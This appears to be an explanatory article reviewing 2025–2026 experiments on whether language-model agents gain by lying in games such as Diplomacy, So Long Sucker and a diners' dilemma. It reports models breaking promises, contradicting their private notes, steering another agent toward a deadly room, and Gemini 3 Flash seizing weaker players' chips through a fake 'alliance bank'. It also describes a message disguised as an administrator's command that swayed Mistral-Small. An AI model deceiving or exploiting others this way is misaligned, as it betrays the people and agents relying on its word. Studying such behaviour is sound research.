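Kimi K2 broke the most promises and was one of the two highest-scoring models in the Diplomacy test. But Mistral-Small broke promises more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the smallest models, including Mistral-Small, scored lowest. Four models are too few to show a trend, and Duffy and colleagues did not test whether a model scored better in the games where it broke more promises.

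They did not track promises for o3, the other top scorer and the model with the worst reputation for lying, but they did have each player rate its relationships with the other powers from enemy to ally. Powers usually came to dislike a model as its army grew, but o3 had a large army and stayed on good terms with them. Either its opponents did not notice its lies, or it lied to them less than the stories about the earlier games suggest.

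Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's reluctance to take centres from its friends was holding it back. To test this, they ran the same contest without conversation. o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1, which fits their explanation. If o3 had owed its success to clever lies, its lead would more likely have shrunk, since it could not lie in the silent games. However, the margin of error for the first gap is so large that the change could easily be due to chance.

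Carelessness and aggression can also distort the relation between lying and winning. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes 54 one-on-one war games among 15 models and reports a weak link between avoiding illegal actions and winning. About 58% of the illegal actions came from mistakes about the state of the game or what the fog of war concealed. A careless Diplomacy model would break promises by accident and also lose more games, so lying would appear harmful even if false messages had no effect on the outcome. Lying might instead appear to help if aggressive models break more promises and win more games because they attack often.

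### When longer games reversed the ranking

In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B played 146 games of So Long Sucker against one another. Copies of Gemini played another 16 among themselves. To win, a player has to outlast every ally. The short games, with three chips per player, took about 17 turns. The longest, with seven chips per player as in the original rules, took about 54.

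Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives the share of games each model won, with and without conversation.

| Model | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

The headline result is that Gemini rose from 9% in the short games to 90% in the long ones, while GPT-OSS fell from 67% to 10%. Apart Research concludes that skill at deception grows with the complexity of a task, and that simple tests therefore underestimate it. But the headline compares short games played in silence with long games played with conversation. (A chart on the project's page labels all of them as talking games, which the table contradicts.)

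When the games became longer, Gemini gained about 61 percentage points without conversation and about 55 with it. Longer games therefore helped Gemini at least as much when it could not talk, so most of the reversal must come from how it played its chips.

Talking seemed to help Gemini. In the short games, its win rate was 26 percentage points higher with conversation than without, and the percentages are consistent with 43 games of each kind, enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. In the long games the difference was 20 points, but those percentages could come from as few as ten games of each kind, where a difference of 20 points is only two wins. The results also don't show whether Gemini gained from lying, making honest deals or confusing the other players.

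The models could also write notes that the other players did not see, and in 107 cases a model's notes contradicted what it said in public. Gemini was responsible for 41 of these and Kimi for 38, yet Kimi never won more than a sixth of the games under any conditions, so lying was not enough to win. Some of Kimi's false statements may not have been lies, since one person who played against it found that it kept making mistakes about who held which chips.

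The other measures of deception are weaker. Apart Research counts 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini, far more than from any other model, but this is the total for four stock expressions, including "obviously" and "as promised", which can appear in true sentences. The page also attributes nine private contradictions to GPT-OSS, although GPT-OSS never used its private notes.

### Private plans, announcements and meals

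Shi and colleagues had groups of five models play six games, and used a better way to separate lies from changes of mind. In each of ten rounds, the agents wrote private plans, made public announcements one after another, and then chose their actions in private. For example, an agent lied if it planned to order an expensive meal, announced a cheap one and then ordered the expensive one. If it planned and announced a cheap meal but ordered an expensive one, it had broken a sincere promise.

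In the groups that broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches appeared in the agents' private plans. But in a game where somebody had to volunteer to take a loss for the group, only 4.5% of the breaches by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared in its plans. A written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Agents also had to state separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

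In the diners' game, five agents split a bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 points to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive meal gives a diner 5 more points and adds 6 to the bill. The diner pays only a fifth of that, or 1.2, and so gains 3.8, while each of the others loses 1.2. Each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal, but only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

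The three models behaved very differently when they played against copies of themselves.

| Group of five | Broken announcements | Usual behaviour | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Announced expensive, ordered cheap | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Announced cheap, ordered expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Announced expensive, ordered expensive | 2.00 |

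The Llama and GPT agents broke their word almost equally often, but the Llama agents earned 50% more points. The Claude agents were far more honest than the GPT agents and earned the same. Points depended only on the meals ordered, and agents that broke their word could be ordering either more or less than they had announced. The Llama agents told an unusual kind of lie that left the others better off. Even so, they gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5.

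A second reason these groups can't show whether lying helps an agent win is that all five agents were the same model and lied at about the same rate, so no liar had an honest opponent to take points from.

Honest agents did get the best result in a game where the players' interests were more closely aligned. Each agent chose a level of effort from 0 to 5, and the reward depended on the lowest effort anyone made. Five Claude agents kept every announcement and earned 5 points a round, the most possible. But even in this game, more honest agents did not always earn more. Llama agents broke 25% of their announcements and earned 2.44 points, while GPT agents broke 15% and earned 0.62.

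### Who gained in the mixed groups

Groups that combine two models are more like Diplomacy, because one model can do well at the other's expense. The following table shows the results of the diners' game when one agent used a different model from the other four and announced its order last.

| Odd agent | Other four | Announcements broken by odd agent | Announcements broken by others | Odd agent's points | Others' points |
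|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 71% | 88% | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 67% | 26% | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 51% | 83% | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 15% | 83% | 5.54 | 1.98 |

Llama lost every time, but in three of the four groups the side that earned more had broken its word less often. The clearest case is the single Claude agent, which kept 85% of its announcements and earned nearly three times as much as the Llama agents in its group. It earned more mostly by ordering expensive meals while they ordered cheap ones.

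Shi and colleagues argue that the gaps arose because Llama treated an announcement as a commitment and adjusted its own order to it, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. This explanation fits the group with four GPT agents, which broke their word constantly, better than the group with four Claude agents. Judging by their points, the Claude agents nearly always ordered expensive meals, so they can have falsely announced cheap ones only about a quarter of the time. Llama ordered a cheap meal in about 55% of rounds, probably often after most of the others had openly announced expensive ones.

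In the abstract for their conference presentation, Shi and colleagues report payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points in mixed groups. Their detailed results include a gap of 4.49 in the diners' game and one of 8.51 in a game about a crowded bar, but they write in the main text that gaps in the bar game stayed below 0.40.

The 8.51 gap illustrates how little a payoff gap may have to do with exploitation. Going to the bar was worth 10 points if fewer than half the agents went, and staying home was worth nothing. Four Llama agents nearly always said they would go and then stayed home. A single Claude agent, which announced last, after hearing all of them, often went anyway and averaged 8.55 points. It took nothing from the Llama agents and gained because it did not act on their false announcements.

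Trust also grew without improving anyone's score. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the diners' game, both models began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meals truthfully, and their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but every agent kept earning exactly 2 points. The agents trusted one another to tell the truth about selfish plans, and none used that trust to arrange a better deal. Meta's argument for honesty also requires that trusted players receive help.

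*Four Bridges* (2026), a more recent experiment, compares a wider range of lying rates in a game with several food rooms and a death room that only one agent knows about. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% of games when it was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and in all games when it was Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 usually kept quiet or endorsed a plan that sent someone there.

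Across all models, the informed agent ended up alone in a food room in 91% of games, and this rate varied little with its behaviour. Its advantage seems to have come from knowing where the danger was. Lying added little because the agent would probably have got the room anyway. In Diplomacy, a false assurance can help much more because it may persuade a neighbour to leave a supply centre undefended.

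### When talking helps, whether or not it is true

Conversation can raise scores for reasons unrelated to honesty. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of small models. In half of the games, each player wrote one sentence to the other before every choice, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had written theirs.

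The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also cooperated more and earned between 0.4 and 1.0 extra points a round, depending on the game.

Much of this gain came from getting agents to stop alternating between cooperation and betrayal. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents that used the model Qwen 2.5 switched actions at every opportunity, often in step with their partner. In the prisoner's dilemma that Lorè and colleagues used, two players get 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 each when both betray. A pair that switches together between these outcomes averages 2 points each per round, so any message that makes them settle on cooperation gains each player 1 point per round.

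The results of Lorè and colleagues are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues. In the diners' game, agents announced their plans in every round and many still chose the selfish meal, because talk did not change what they stood to gain. In the two-player games, talk helped models that had not been following a steady policy. Lorè and colleagues measured how steadily the models behaved but not whether their messages were true, so false messages could have steadied them as much as sincere ones. Strong Diplomacy players already follow a steady policy, so talk would not help them in this way.

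### Instructions and easy targets

A model's instructions can affect its results more than its honesty does. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to stop holding and attack, its wins as France rose from three games out of ten to nine. The new instructions described its units as "conquistadors, not castle guards" and gave it more examples of support orders. If the researchers had compared only lying and winning, they might have attributed the extra wins to what the model said while attacking.

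Another test included direct instructions to lie. It started from a position in 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to improve these relationships. In each set of 20 trials it had to use a particular method, such as reasoning, lying or apologising sincerely. Mistral-Small played the other six powers.

Lies persuaded a power to stop regarding Turkey as an enemy in 11% of attempts. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy did worse, but sincere apologies did much better than those appeals, so lying was not the only effective tactic. The test ended after one round of negotiation, before anyone could discover a lie or retaliate. It also measured only what the other powers said about Turkey, which may not have gained any centres as a result.

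In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents shared a natural resource, built armies and could declare whom they would attack. Some agents made false declarations even when the instructions had not mentioned lying. Explicit permission to deceive made deception more common, mainly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct backstabbing. The agents lied less when they learned how much of the shared resource was left. The same model can therefore lie at different rates in two experiments just because the researchers described the game differently.

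Some games require lying. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes matches of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team has to mislead the good team about who its members are. According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), GPT-6 Astra came first after 386 games, 430 rating points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. With that gap, the stronger side should win about 92% of contests. Such a ranking measures how well models perform when the rules require lies, but it doesn't show whether a player who is free to be honest would gain by lying.

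The success of a lie also depends on who hears it. Duffy and colleagues tried a message disguised as a compulsory command from an administrator. It changed Mistral-Small's attitude to Turkey in 31% of attempts, nearly three times as often as ordinary lies. A stronger model or an experienced person would probably have ignored it. Kimi K2 was aggressive towards weak opponents in Diplomacy but more restrained against strong ones, so its 51.2% rate of broken promises might not hold against stronger opponents.

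Gemini 3 Flash changed its behavior even more in So Long Sucker. Against weaker models, it repeatedly offered to hold their chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to give them back. Later it declared the bank closed and kept the chips. In the 16 games between four copies of Gemini, no copy mentioned a bank, and they agreed to take turns instead. Each copy won about a quarter of these games, but four identical players would average that whether they cooperated or cheated.
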